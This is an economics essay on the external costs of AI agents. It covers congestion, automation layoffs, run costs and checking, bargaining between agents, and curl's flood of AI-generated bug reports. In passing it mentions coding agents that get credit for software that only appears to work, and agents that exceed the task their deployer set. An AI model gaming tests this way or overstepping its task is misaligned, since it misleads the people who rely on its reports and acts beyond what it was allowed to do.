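# The external costs of deploying large numbers of AI agents

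## What an external cost is, and which harms of AI agents count as one

An external cost, or negative externality, is a cost that an action imposes on people who did not agree to it and that the actor does not pay. Smoke from a factory is the textbook example. The idea also applies to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and take several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. An agent's deployer is the person or organisation that sets it to work and gains from what it does. Because agents cost little to run, deployers use them for jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do, and other people bear part of the cost of those jobs.

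A homeowner who needs a new boiler might phone three plumbers herself. With an agent, she can ask thirty for quotations, and the agent finds the addresses, describes the job, answers the plumbers' questions and ranks the replies. Suppose the run costs her $1, including the minute she spends checking the result, and the wider search saves her $40. That dollar is her private cost. It is also the agent's running cost, which is what a deployer pays for one more run, including human checking. Each of the twenty-seven extra plumbers spends ten minutes on a quotation, worth perhaps $10 of working time, and nearly all of them get nothing for it. Their time is an external cost of $270. The social cost is the sum of the private and external costs, or $271. These figures are invented, but they show how a task can benefit the deployer even when its social cost is greater than the savings.

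This harms other customers as well as the plumbers. A household across town with no heating waits longer for a reply because the plumbers are busy pricing a boiler they will never install. This is congestion, an external cost that rises with the number of users, as when each request lengthens the queue for the rest. One household's agent adds little to the wait, but the delay becomes significant when a whole town uses them.

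### Pigou and Coase

The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea its classic form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), although *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that he did not use the word "externality". He started from the gap between what an activity costs the person doing it and what it costs society. A factory owner pays for coal and labour, but no price includes the soot on his neighbours' houses, so he burns more coal than he would if he had to pay for that damage too. Pigou proposed a tax on each unit of the activity equal to the damage that one more unit does, now known as a corrective or Pigouvian tax. The owner then burns coal only where it is worth more to him than the combined cost of the coal, the labour and the damage. Economists who followed Pigou also considered making the owner liable for the damage, or keeping factories out of residential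 districts. There may have been fewer of these economists than later accounts suggest. Medema (2020), a historian of economics, describes a literature in which externalities came up rarely, and then mostly in discussions of whether a competitive market could be efficient.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that all three remedies often lead to bad results because they start from the wrong question. Harm is reciprocal, since sparing the neighbours means hurting the factory owner, and the task is "to avoid the more serious harm" (reprinted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023). His main example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land, where two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6. If the rancher is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only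 two, and he gives up that $3 by keeping the third. Either way he weighs the same $3 against the value of the meat and keeps the same number of steers, so the law affects only who ends up richer. This result assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase himself called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps it, and that can easily cost more than the bargain is worth. Many readers passed over this part of the article. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists took to the first four sections, which fill seven and a half of the forty-four pages, and were less interested in working through the rest.

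Both halves of Coase's argument apply to the boiler example. If plumbers ignored every enquiry from an agent, the household would lose a choice it values, so it is not obvious that the household should give way. A bargain is also easy to strike, because a plumber can announce a $5 charge for each quotation, and the owner will then request only those worth at least $5 to her. The family with no heating cannot bargain this way, because it does not know whose agents are ahead of it in the queue, and avoiding an hour's delay is not worth negotiating with each of their owners. The Mercatus Center's *Externality* quotes a definition by the economist Bryan Caplan that includes this difficulty. He defines negative externalities as costs that people cannot feasibly charge others for not imposing.

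### Price effects and transfers

Suppose that the flood of enquiries makes the plumbers compete harder and cut their prices. They did not agree to this loss of income either, but households keep every dollar the plumbers lose. Economists call this a price effect, or pecuniary externality, which is a loss to others that comes only through changed prices or wages and is normally matched by someone else's gain. Holcombe and Sobel (2001) argue in *Public Policy Toward Pecuniary Externalities* that such effects do not misallocate resources and that markets cannot work efficiently without them. They add that politicians rarely distinguish between the two kinds of loss, and waste resources when they try to prevent price effects. Margolis applies the distinction to technology and finds that some of the "network externalities" economists have described are only price effects, not market failures.

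A transfer resembles a price effect but needs no change in prices. Money passes from one person to another, as with a tax or a state pension, and the two together have as much as before. A transfer may be grossly unfair in who ends up with the money, but it isn't an external cost in the economist's sense, because an external cost reduces the total that people have.

To tell them apart, *Anatomy of market failure II* recommends a 1962 paper by the economists James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine, who argued that only some effects on third parties are relevant to policy. Roughly, an effect is relevant if the actor could change what she does so that the people affected gain and she does not lose, allowing for payments between them. The wasted quotations pass this test because the plumbers could pay the owner $50 to ask only three of them, and everybody would come out ahead. The price cuts don't,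 because customers would pay about as much to bring prices down as the plumbers would pay to keep them up.

### Jobs lost to agents

Suppose an insurer replaces a claims clerk with an agent. The clerk loses her wage, the insurer saves most of it, and if insurers compete, policyholders eventually pay less. This looks like a price effect, though a painful one. Forecasts tend to show both the gains and the losses. Verschuere and Cameron expect long-run output gains from AI of about $2 trillion in the United States, along with falling prices and the loss of about 20 million jobs. Faivre and Cen likewise write that the substitution of AI for labour "is not itself an externality", though they think some of its consequences may be. Governments lose payroll taxes just when more people need support, and when many workers with the same skills lose their jobs together, each has less chance of finding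 a similar job.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue that layoffs carry a real external cost, and that much of it falls on other firms because the workers who lose their wages are also customers.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a number of identical firms that sell to the same public, and each firm decides what share of its tasks to hand from people to AI. If a worker earns $100 for a task that AI can do for $30, the firm saves $70 by automating it. The worker recovers 30% of her old wage through a new job or benefits, so her income falls by $70. Workers spend half of their income on what these firms sell, so the industry loses $35 in sales for each task it automates. (The ratios are the paper's illustrative ones; the dollar amounts are added here.) If seven firms share the industry's sales equally, the firm that automated the task bears $5 of that loss and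 its six rivals together bear $30.

Tasks get harder to hand over as a firm works down its list, so each firm stops where the trouble of integrating the next one uses up the gain. A single firm reckons the gain at $65, the saving less its own $5 of lost sales. The seven firms together would reckon it at $35. In symbols, write *s* for the saving per task, *ℓ* for the sales lost per task, *N* for the number of firms and *k* for how steeply the difficulty rises:

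- share of tasks that each firm automates: (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*) / *k*
- share that would give the firms the highest joint profit: (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*
- the gap between them: *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*) / *k*

With *k* at $100, the firms automate 65% of their tasks, although they would earn the most by automating 35%. The gap widens as the number of firms grows, and it disappears for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss of sales.

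Foresight does not close the gap, because a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. Bargaining between firms, of the kind Coase described, does not close it either. An agreement among only some firms leaves out the harm to those outside it. If all the firms joined, each would gain by breaking the agreement, and no firm can observe another's operations well enough to detect a breach. Workers cannot close the gap by bargaining with their own employer, because the part of the loss that the employer ignores falls on rival firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation closes the gap. In the example, the tax would be $30 a task.

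The result depends on displaced workers losing income. If they recovered their full wage, *ℓ* and the external cost would both be zero. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little. The result depends equally on how owners use the money they save by automating. The basic model assumes that they spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the externality vanishes once owners spend a fraction *ℓ*/*s* of their profits there. In the example, this is one half, the same fraction that workers spend. The price effect therefore becomes an inefficiency through two assumptions together, that workers do not fully recover their income and that owners do not spend enough of the savings to replace the workers' lost spending.

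That is partly realistic, since owners do tend to spend a smaller share of their income than workers. But money that leaves one industry is often spent in another, and the model has only one industry and no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answer that having many industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in each would cut spending in all the others.

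A more basic difficulty is that, in the simplest version of the model, AI and people produce the same output, so the quantity of goods never falls. When spending drops, prices drop too, and customers save what firms lose. The paper measures welfare in money, as profits plus wages, and acknowledges that when AI produces more than a person would, this measure understates what people gain from cheaper goods. Measured in goods, the loss is the work that displaced people would have done while they sit idle, plus the effort firms spend on automating tasks where AI barely pays. This loss is real, but it is more an unemployment problem than a shortage of customers. Beraja and Zorzi, whose work Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss, find an inefficiency that does not depend on lost sales. In their account, workers cannot borrow enough to support themselves while they move to new jobs, and firms ignore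 this hardship, so even a single firm on its own would automate too much.

The evidence on how much income displaced workers recover is mixed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research from 1993 that found large and lasting losses of earnings after layoffs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers cost 70% of the human wage. Their arrival raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points, yet 94% of dismissed workers eventually find work again, though not necessarily at their previous wage. When the simulation rules out dismissals, AI still reduces human employment by about five people, in a market that began with 250 positions, because AI applicants win the openings. A count of layoffs would miss people who are never hired. These findings don't settle what real employers will do.

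A later paper, *The Capability Transfer* (2026), considers what happens if automation makes new work harder to find, either because displaced workers compete for the same vacancies or because a firm's use of AI erodes its own staff's skills. If all firms are alike, the corrective tax of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas is the same in both cases. If firms automate at different rates, the erosion of skills causes the larger total loss.

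Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas claim to have found a weakness in the economy, not a crisis already under way. It would show up as profits falling during mass layoffs, and they accept that too few workers have been displaced so far for this to happen. For now, it is safest to classify a job lost to an agent as a price effect, with a real cost for as long as the worker is idle or cannot borrow.

### Valid claims and races

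A widower has been entitled to a heating allowance for six years but has never claimed it because the form is twenty pages long. An agent now fills it in for him in ten minutes. Taxpayers pay more as a result, and they had no say in his decision to use an agent. But the payment is a transfer, and the legislature voted for it. Losses that reach people through the tax system are called "fiscal externalities", a term that *Externalities primer* (2012) credits to Edgar Browning. The primer notes that they would count as price effects under Buchanan and Stubblebine's definition, although they operate outside the market.

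The widower's claim does use real resources. An official has to read it, and if thousands of such claims arrive in the same month, the congestion makes everyone wait longer, including people who filled in the form by hand. That delay doesn't mean the claim should not have been made. A state that relies on a tedious form to hold down the number of claimants saves money at the expense of people like the widower. Coase's point about reciprocal harm has some force here, because preventing the queue would mean keeping him from his allowance. An invalid claim is worse because it takes just as much of the official's time without benefiting anyone who is entitled to anything.

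Races between firms often create external costs, even though they look like price effects. Two online shops might each spend $5,000 a month on agents that rewrite product listings to rank above the other shop's. If only one shop did this, it would take $20,000 of profit from its rival, which is a transfer. When both do it, the rankings end up where they began, and the shops have spent $10,000 a month on computing. Each shop has imposed a cost on the other, which must now spend money to keep its place. The Mercatus Center uses the term "positional externalities" for such contests, in which people waste resources to keep up with one another.

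Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find the same pattern in their model when AI produces more per task than a person does. Each firm expects to take customers from its rivals, but all of them expand equally and the gains cancel. They call this a Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Better AI makes the excess automation in their model worse, but they add that this does not make better AI harmful on balance, because goods also get cheaper. Similarly, if the two shops' agents correct wrong descriptions or find ways to cut prices, customers gain and the race is ordinary competition. The money the shops spend on the race is wasted to the extent that it benefits nobody else.

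### Why deployers overlook these costs

The simplest reason deployers ignore these costs is that they fall on other people. Faivre and Cen give two examples. False or unreliable text costs almost nothing to generate, but readers, platforms and public institutions have to check and correct it. Data centres can also raise electricity bills for people who live nearby. A deployer can ignore such costs without being callous, because it doesn't see them.

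It may also be impossible to trace the harm to any one deployer. The family with no heating cannot tell which of two hundred agents delayed the reply it was waiting for, and probably no single agent did. Faivre and Cen report the same problem with misinformation and discrimination, where the harm is spread out and hard to trace to a particular system or output. If nobody can identify the deployer responsible, the people harmed have no one to sue or bargain with. A tax on every use of an agent would still be possible, but it would charge careful and careless deployers alike.

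Other costs appear only years later, and some of these are not external. A firm that gives all its junior work to agents may find in ten years that it has no experienced staff, and it will bear that loss itself. *The Capability Transfer* therefore treats a firm's loss of capability as an agency problem, meaning a conflict between the firm's managers and its owners, rather than as a second externality. The loss becomes external when other employers or clients were relying on those skills, as they usually are.

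The most familiar external cost of AI agents is crowding, which occurs when they send more applications, claims and messages than courts, public offices, employers and volunteer projects have people to read. Agents can also do damage when many of them act alike at the same moment, or when one exceeds the task its deployer set. Over a longer period, they can erode skills, the capacity to check work, and the variety in what people write and how they think. A shift in shared values, the things that most members of a society consider important and use to judge conduct and institutions, is the hardest effect to classify, because people's standard for what counts as a cost may also have shifted by the time they assess it.

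## Why low running costs lead to too much use

The homeowner who asked thirty plumbers for a quotation ran her agent because it saved her $40 and cost her $1. Deployers in general follow the same rule. If *b* is the benefit of a run to its deployer and *c* is the running cost, the deployer goes ahead whenever *b* is greater than *c*. If *e* is the external cost, society gains only when *b* is greater than *c* + *e*, which in her case came to $271. It is tempting to conclude that cheaper agents must make matters worse, by an argument like this:

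1. Deployers run an agent whenever *b* is greater than *c*.
2. Many runs also have an external cost, *e*, which deployers leave out of the sum.
3. Deployers therefore make some runs whose benefit lies between *c* and *c* + *e*, and each of those runs does more harm than good.
4. Running costs have fallen a long way.
5. The loss from such runs has therefore grown.

Steps 1 to 3 apply Pigou's reasoning about the factory owner to agents. Step 4 is broadly true, though the evidence is more mixed than claims of collapsing prices suggest. Step 5 does not follow from the others, because cheaper agents mean more runs but increase the loss only if a further condition holds.

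### What a run costs in late 2026

AI companies generally charge developers by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million tokens of new input and $10 per million tokens of output. At those rates, a deployer pays ten cents for an agent to read 30,000 tokens, about the length of a long report, and write 4,000.

Real agents often cost more because they read the same material many times. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared three kinds of coding task and found that agents keep feeding what they have gathered back into the model, which makes an agent's task cost far more than a chat about code, even with a discount for repeated text. At GPT-6 Sol's discounted rate of 20 cents per million tokens, reading those 30,000 tokens ten more times would add six cents. Costs also varied widely between tasks and between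 runs, so a deployer may not know *c* in advance.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token fell by about 7% a year for a given model, but by about 40% a year for a given level of ability, because companies kept releasing better models at much the same price. The 95% interval around the 40% figure is wide, from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall at a given level of ability came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the data show no further fall in the first seven months of 2026.

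The price of a completed task can change differently from the price per token, because one model may need many more tokens than another to do the same job. Emberson and Roodman, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023 for a buyer who always takes the cheapest route. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark result falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per task and withdrew the per-task result of an earlier version. The paper's three per-task series differ in whether they show the price rising or falling, and all of them are compatible with no change.

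Those series are too limited to contradict Epoch AI's estimate. They use token counts from the summer of 2026 for every earlier month, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a given level. Epoch AI's measure is also more relevant here, since a deployer with a task worth fifty cents will look for the cheapest model that can do it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, observes that the cost per task has risen sharply as models have become able to complete longer tasks. For tasks of the length that a model completes half the time, it estimates the cost at roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not grown. However, half of the attempts at that length fail, so someone has to check the work to find the failures.

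Checking therefore often costs more than the run itself. If the checker's time is worth $60 an hour, like the plumbers', one minute of checking costs $1, ten times as much as the ten-cent run. Automated checks are cheaper but miss things. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), attempts at one benchmark with a single round of automated checking cost $0.47 on average and succeeded 62.7% of the time, which is $0.75 per success. The best models still need supervision. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test on Epoch AI's own work tasks, in which none of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it sets for an employee.

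Human checking does not get cheaper as fast as computing does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) attributes this to the scarcity of experts and the time mistakes take to show, and argues that the widening cost gap pushes deployers to skip checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly points out that software teams gain no reviewers when their agents write more code. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which machines can check 20% of the work and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If the agents doubled their output and the staff stayed the same, the share would drop to 40%.

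According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), it still pays for a firm to check everything when checking costs much less than doing the work, as when a tool copies details out of documents, but not when checking an answer costs nearly as much as making the decision from scratch.

Epoch AI calculates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. In October 2026 Epoch AI predicted hundreds of millions of AI agents, and wrote that the computing capacity under construction could support more agents than there are workers in the United States. The number of agents actually at work may be much lower than the hardware could support.

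### A thousand possible uses

Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible uses, with benefits to deployers spread evenly from $0 to $10, and each run costs other people $2. If the running cost is $5, deployers make the 500 runs that are worth more than $5 to them. Only 300 of those are worth more than the full cost of $7. The other 200 fall short of it by between $0 and $2, or $1 on average. The welfare loss, which is the value lost when an activity happens more or less than is best for everyone together, is therefore $200.

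If the running cost drops to ten cents, deployers make 990 runs, while the best number is 790. The 200 extra runs again lose $1 each on average, so the loss is still $200. The total harm to other people nearly doubles, from $1,000 to $1,980, but deployers' gains grow much faster, and the total net value of all the runs rises from $250 to about $2,920.

The loss stays the same when the running cost falls because the wasteful runs are always those whose benefit exceeds the running cost by less than $2. A use worth $6 was wasteful when computing and checking cost $5, but it is well worth making when they cost ten cents. Less valuable uses are now the wasteful ones, and if benefits are spread evenly, there are exactly as many of them. If *d* is the number of uses per dollar of benefit and *e* is the external cost of each use, the loss is ½*de*², which does not depend on the running cost *c*.

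Lower running costs increase the loss from overuse only if the external cost per run rises with the number of runs, or if there are more potential low-value uses than high-value ones.

Congestion is the first of these. Suppose that one more run costs other people *N*/250 dollars when there are already *N* runs. That cost is $2 at 500 runs, as before, but $3.96 at 990. Deployers still choose the same number of runs as before, because they don't pay this cost. The best number of runs is now 357 at the higher running cost and 707 at the lower one, and the loss rises from about $143 to about $560 when the running cost falls.

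| | Running cost $5 | Running cost $0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that deployers make | 500 | 990 |
| **External cost fixed at $2** | | |
| Best number of runs | 300 | 790 |
| Welfare loss | $200 | $200 |
| Total net value | $250 | $2,920 |
| **External cost of *N*/250** | | |
| Best number of runs | 357 | 707 |
| Welfare loss | $143 | $560 |
| Total net value | $750 | $2,940 |

Even with congestion, cheaper agents leave society better off in this example. The loss is 16% of the value that the best number of runs would produce at either running cost, but it is larger in dollars at the lower one because there is more value to lose. Whether society gains depends on how fast congestion builds up. If the external cost were *N*/50, five times as steep, the runs would do net harm of $1,250 at the higher running cost and about $4,900 at the lower one.

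The other possibility, which is much like what happened with email spam, is that the external cost is again fixed at $2 per use but there are 10,000 additional uses worth fifty cents each. At a running cost of $5, nobody runs them. At ten cents, deployers run all 10,000 and gain forty cents on each, or $4,000 in total, while other people bear $20,000 of costs. The net loss of $16,000 far exceeds the $2,920 of value from the original thousand uses.

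People will probably find many new uses of small value for agents. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that people will use agents for tasks they would never have attempted themselves, because agents lower the threshold of what is "worth doing". They expect agents to be adopted first in high-stakes markets such as housing and job search. Rothschild, discussing their work in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, adds that the returns may later come from huge numbers of low-stakes transactions, some worth less than a cent, which would be impractical with a person involved.

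Neither work counts such uses, and the available survey evidence mostly concerns work that people already thought worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* includes a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, run with the polling firm Ipsos, in which one in five said that AI now does tasks they once gave to a colleague or contractor.

The $16,000 loss also depends on the low-value uses burdening other people, and many won't. An agent that sorts its owner's holiday photographs, for example, costs others nothing beyond a little electricity. If a use has a benefit of fifty cents and a running cost of ten, it becomes wasteful once it costs others more than forty cents, which at $60 an hour is twenty-four seconds of a person's time. An agent that sends someone something to read will easily exceed that, but work confined to the deployer's own files usually won't.

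### Savings from skipping the check

The ten-cent running cost in the example doesn't cover a human check, and one minute of checking would raise it to $1.10. Suppose the check catches mistakes that would cost other people an extra dollar per run, so that skipping it raises *e* from $2 to $3. In the original example of 1,000 uses, deployers who stop checking gain $940 in total, but partly by shifting costs to other people, who lose an extra $1,190. Total net value therefore falls by $250. The welfare loss rises by the same amount, from $200 to $450, because it grows with the square of *e*.

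Deployers do not always check their agents too little. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that decide both how much AI capacity to buy and how much to spend on verification, such as hidden tests that stop a coding agent from getting credit for software that only appears to work. When the agents create no risk common to all the firms, a small coordinated cut in verification would make society better off. When they do create such a risk, society gains if firms move a little of their spending from capacity to verification, even where adding verification without cutting capacity would not help. In that case, the model implies that using somewhat fewer agents under closer control is better than simply adding more checks.

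### Receivers with agents of their own

AI agents can make messages cheaper to receive as well as to send. Suppose the recipients of the 10,000 fifty-cent uses have an agent screen the messages at ten cents each. If no person needs to look at them, *e* drops from $2 to ten cents, and the uses produce a gain of $3,000 instead of a loss of $16,000.

In practice the screening agent will pass some messages on to a person, each taking $2 of that person's time. The gain is $2,000 if it passes on 5% of them and zero at 15%, and at 30% there is a loss of $3,000. So a mediocre filter removes most of the problem, and a good one can remove all of it. This is probably the best objection to the argument that cheap agents cause overuse, and it should hold wherever a machine can sort messages reliably and nobody minds it doing so.

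Using agents to screen messages works less well where the law or the parties want a person to decide, as in a court, and where screening a message properly amounts to making the decision. Senders will also adapt. Shahidi and colleagues expect, for example, that sellers facing shoppers with capable agents may invent more elaborate ways to obscure their prices. They also note that some messages were useful partly because they took effort. A carefully written letter used to show an employer that the applicant wanted this job in particular. If every applicant's agent can write one, the employer can no longer tell from the letters who is keen, even if its own agent can read them all for pennies.

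### External benefits

Some runs benefit people other than the deployer. An agent that finds a fault in free software and reports it properly helps everyone who uses the program. If *g* is the benefit to others, society gains from a run when *b* + *g* is greater than *c* + *e*, and deployers make too few runs when *g* is greater than *e*. Shahidi and colleagues describe a more diffuse benefit. When agents consistently pick the better product, manufacturers get a clearer idea of what customers want and have a reason to spend money on making it instead of on persuasion.

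External benefits offset some of the harm on average, and they can also make low running costs reduce waste. Suppose that half of the thousand uses cost other people $2 each and the other half benefit other people by $2 each. At a running cost of $5, deployers make 100 harmful runs too many and 100 helpful runs too few, and each group of 100 accounts for a $100 loss. At ten cents, the loss from harmful runs is still $100, but deployers make nearly all the helpful runs, so the loss from missing ones shrinks to about $10. The total loss falls from $200 to about $110.

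Whether agents help bystanders more often than they burden them is an open question, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare to future research. The answer will differ between activities. A gain for users of free software does nothing for a benefits office with a backlog, so it makes more sense to assess each kind of use separately than to look for one verdict on agents as a whole.

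### Bargaining between agents

Coase's remedy was for the parties to bargain, but bargaining is expensive. Agents might change that. Shahidi and colleagues write that making a deal involves learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them, and agents may be able to do all of this at very low cost. They take the idea from Coase's 1937 article on why firms exist, and do not claim that agents will make bargains over external costs work. But the same costs stood in the way of such bargains in his 1960 article, so it is natural to extend the idea to them.

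*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) describes how such a bargain could work. Two people want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Their agents bid for it, one gives way, and the other pays it compensation, which it can spend on something its owner cares about more. In the same way, the family with no heating could move up the plumbers' queue by paying a few households with less urgent enquiries to wait. Some bargains can be simpler. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, now lets their owners charge agents for each visit, much as a plumber might charge for a quotation. This works because the website can identify visiting agents and refuse them access.

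Bargaining is harder when the harm is spread across many people. Suppose one of the fifty-cent runs does its $2 of harm by costing 200 people one cent each. The deployer gains forty cents, so a deal to stop the run would be worth $1.60, or 0.8 cents for each person affected. At GPT-6 Sol's prices, 0.8 cents buys 800 tokens of output. Each person's agent would have to find the others, agree on a payment and make sure the deployer kept to the deal, all within a few hundred words. That might be possible, and one agreement could cover thousands of similar runs.

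But each of the 200 would still do better by letting the other 199 pay, even when messages are cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues see a similar difficulty in deciding how far markets run by agents should spill over into the ordinary economy. The outcome depends on everyone's choices, and changing it takes collective action.

Low running costs also make blackmail easier. A deployer who can do $2 of harm for ten cents could threaten to make 10,000 useless runs unless paid not to. If people paid, others would make the same threat. Coasean bargaining works only if there is already a rule about who is entitled to do what and a way to enforce it, and AI agents provide neither.

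People who will be harmed later cannot bargain now. Suppose firms give their junior work to agents now, and as a result there are too few experienced engineers in 2040. The clients who will need those engineers may still be at school and do not know they have anything to negotiate. Somebody could appoint an agent to speak for them, but would first have to decide what they will want and how much they would pay for it.

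Negotiation between agents can also cause congestion. Because agents don't run out of patience as people do, they have less reason to settle. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to start negotiations earlier, hold many at once and continue them for longer, for instance by starting talks in January 2026 about a holiday rental for the summer of 2027. Tomašev and colleagues foresee "high-frequency negotiation", similar to the automated trading done in fractions of a second on stock exchanges. They cite early evidence that the more capable assistant tends to get the better deal, which gives each side a reason to buy a stronger one and keep it bargaining. If only machines bargain, the waste is limited to electricity and computing. But a plumber who answers his own messages could lose time haggling with thirty agents over the price.

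## Crowding in courts, public offices, hiring and volunteer projects

A court or a benefits office can handle only a limited number of requests, and the effort of making one used to keep the number down. Claimants had to learn the rules and fill in the form, so people who expected to gain little did not bother. The effort also conveyed information. For example, employers could judge how keen applicants were by how carefully they had written their letters.

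Language models take away most of that effort, which can do two kinds of harm. Suppose an employer used to receive 100 applications, and the 20 with a tailored letter all came from people who badly wanted the job. Now that a model can write the letters, 300 people apply and all of them send a tailored one. The employer has three times as many applications to read, which is congestion. The employer has also lost a signal, because only one in fifteen tailored letters now comes from a keen applicant, when all of them used to.

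How much society loses depends on whom the effort used to keep out. Effort sorts people well when it is easier for the people the receiver wants to hear from. A programmer who understands a job can explain in ten minutes how she would do it, while one who doesn't may need an hour. The twenty-page form for a heating allowance sorted people badly, because old and ill people found it hardest to fill in and needed the money most.

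### Proposals from freelance programmers

The clearest evidence of a lost signal comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post one-off jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied its market for coding jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the freelancer spent on it. Before language models came into general use, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better helped a freelancer win a job as much as bidding $26 less. Bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers as a signal because it took effort, and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job successfully.

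Afterwards, employers gave much less weight to tailoring, which no longer predicted whether a freelancer would finish the job. In April 2023 the website added its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with this tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by fitting a model of the market to data from before language models, then simulating what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Reputation and the other visible facts about a freelancer explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers gave more weight to price. This hurt able freelancers because they tend to have higher costs.

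Those percentages describe a simulated market, and employers in a real one could set a short test or hold interviews. Even in the simulation, the total gain from trade fell by only 1%. Freelancers lost about 4% of their share, mainly through lower wages and fewer jobs, although they saved the time they used to spend on proposals. Employers came out very slightly ahead, because the people they hired were less able but cheaper. Losing the signal hurts able people, but it mostly moves work from them to less able ones, so it is closer to a transfer than to a large welfare loss. However, the simulation isolates the effect of losing the signal, so it leaves out any extra time employers spend reading more applications.

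### Bug reports and code from strangers

Free software depends on strangers who report faults and send in improvements, and on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who check what they send. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a program for transferring data that has many billions of installations. From 2019 the project paid a bounty to people who reported vulnerabilities, faults that an attacker could exploit. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine reports by July 2025. But only about 5% of the reports received that year were genuine, and about 20% were "slop", meaning worthless material from a language model.

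The bounty made it profitable to send reports that were almost certainly worthless. It had paid about $1,100 for each genuine vulnerability, so a report with a 1% chance of success was worth $11 on average to its sender, and a language model could write one for much less.

LWN, a news site about free software, describes several ways Stenberg tried to keep such reports out. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, though not well enough. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026, and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

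The worthless reports soon disappeared, but the total number of reports rose. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15% or 16% of them were genuine, at least as high a share as before AI. By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), curl was getting more than one report a day.

AI models improved around the time curl ended its bounty, so curl's experience alone cannot show which change got rid of the slop. Better models probably mattered more, because maintainers of over two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend.

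At curl, the share of genuine vulnerability reports recovered while the total number of reports grew. In mid-2025, about two reports arrived each week and one in twenty was genuine, or one real vulnerability every ten weeks. At seven reports a week, with 15% of them genuine, there would be about one a week. That is good for curl's users, but the maintainers also have to deal with about six other reports a week, up from about two. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says each issue takes hours to days of work and notes that better reports take longer.

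Some people have advised curl to ignore anything that involved AI. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, replies that every recent report involved AI to some extent and that most are accurate, so ignoring them would leave users with real vulnerabilities. The project closed its reporting channel for all of July 2026 instead. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that the maintainers went back to reviewing new features and took holidays, and that no emergency arose. Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had gained from the pause, though he doubted it.

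The relief did not last. In one week in October, the project received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026). It then decided to handle all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help.

In November, a scan by the AI company Anthropic produced a single e-mail listing 45 supposed vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. Nearly two weeks after the e-mail, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing.

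Because curl had signed up for the scan, the maintainers' work on it was not an external cost. The same e-mail from a stranger would have imposed one, even though curl's users would have benefited just as much. A handful of maintainers do most of the work that such reports create, and more of the gain could go towards paying them. During the July closure, curl promised to keep supporting its paying customers, which gave other companies a reason to become customers, but none did. Stenberg took this to mean they were not worried. They may also have expected the maintainers to fix any serious problem for free.

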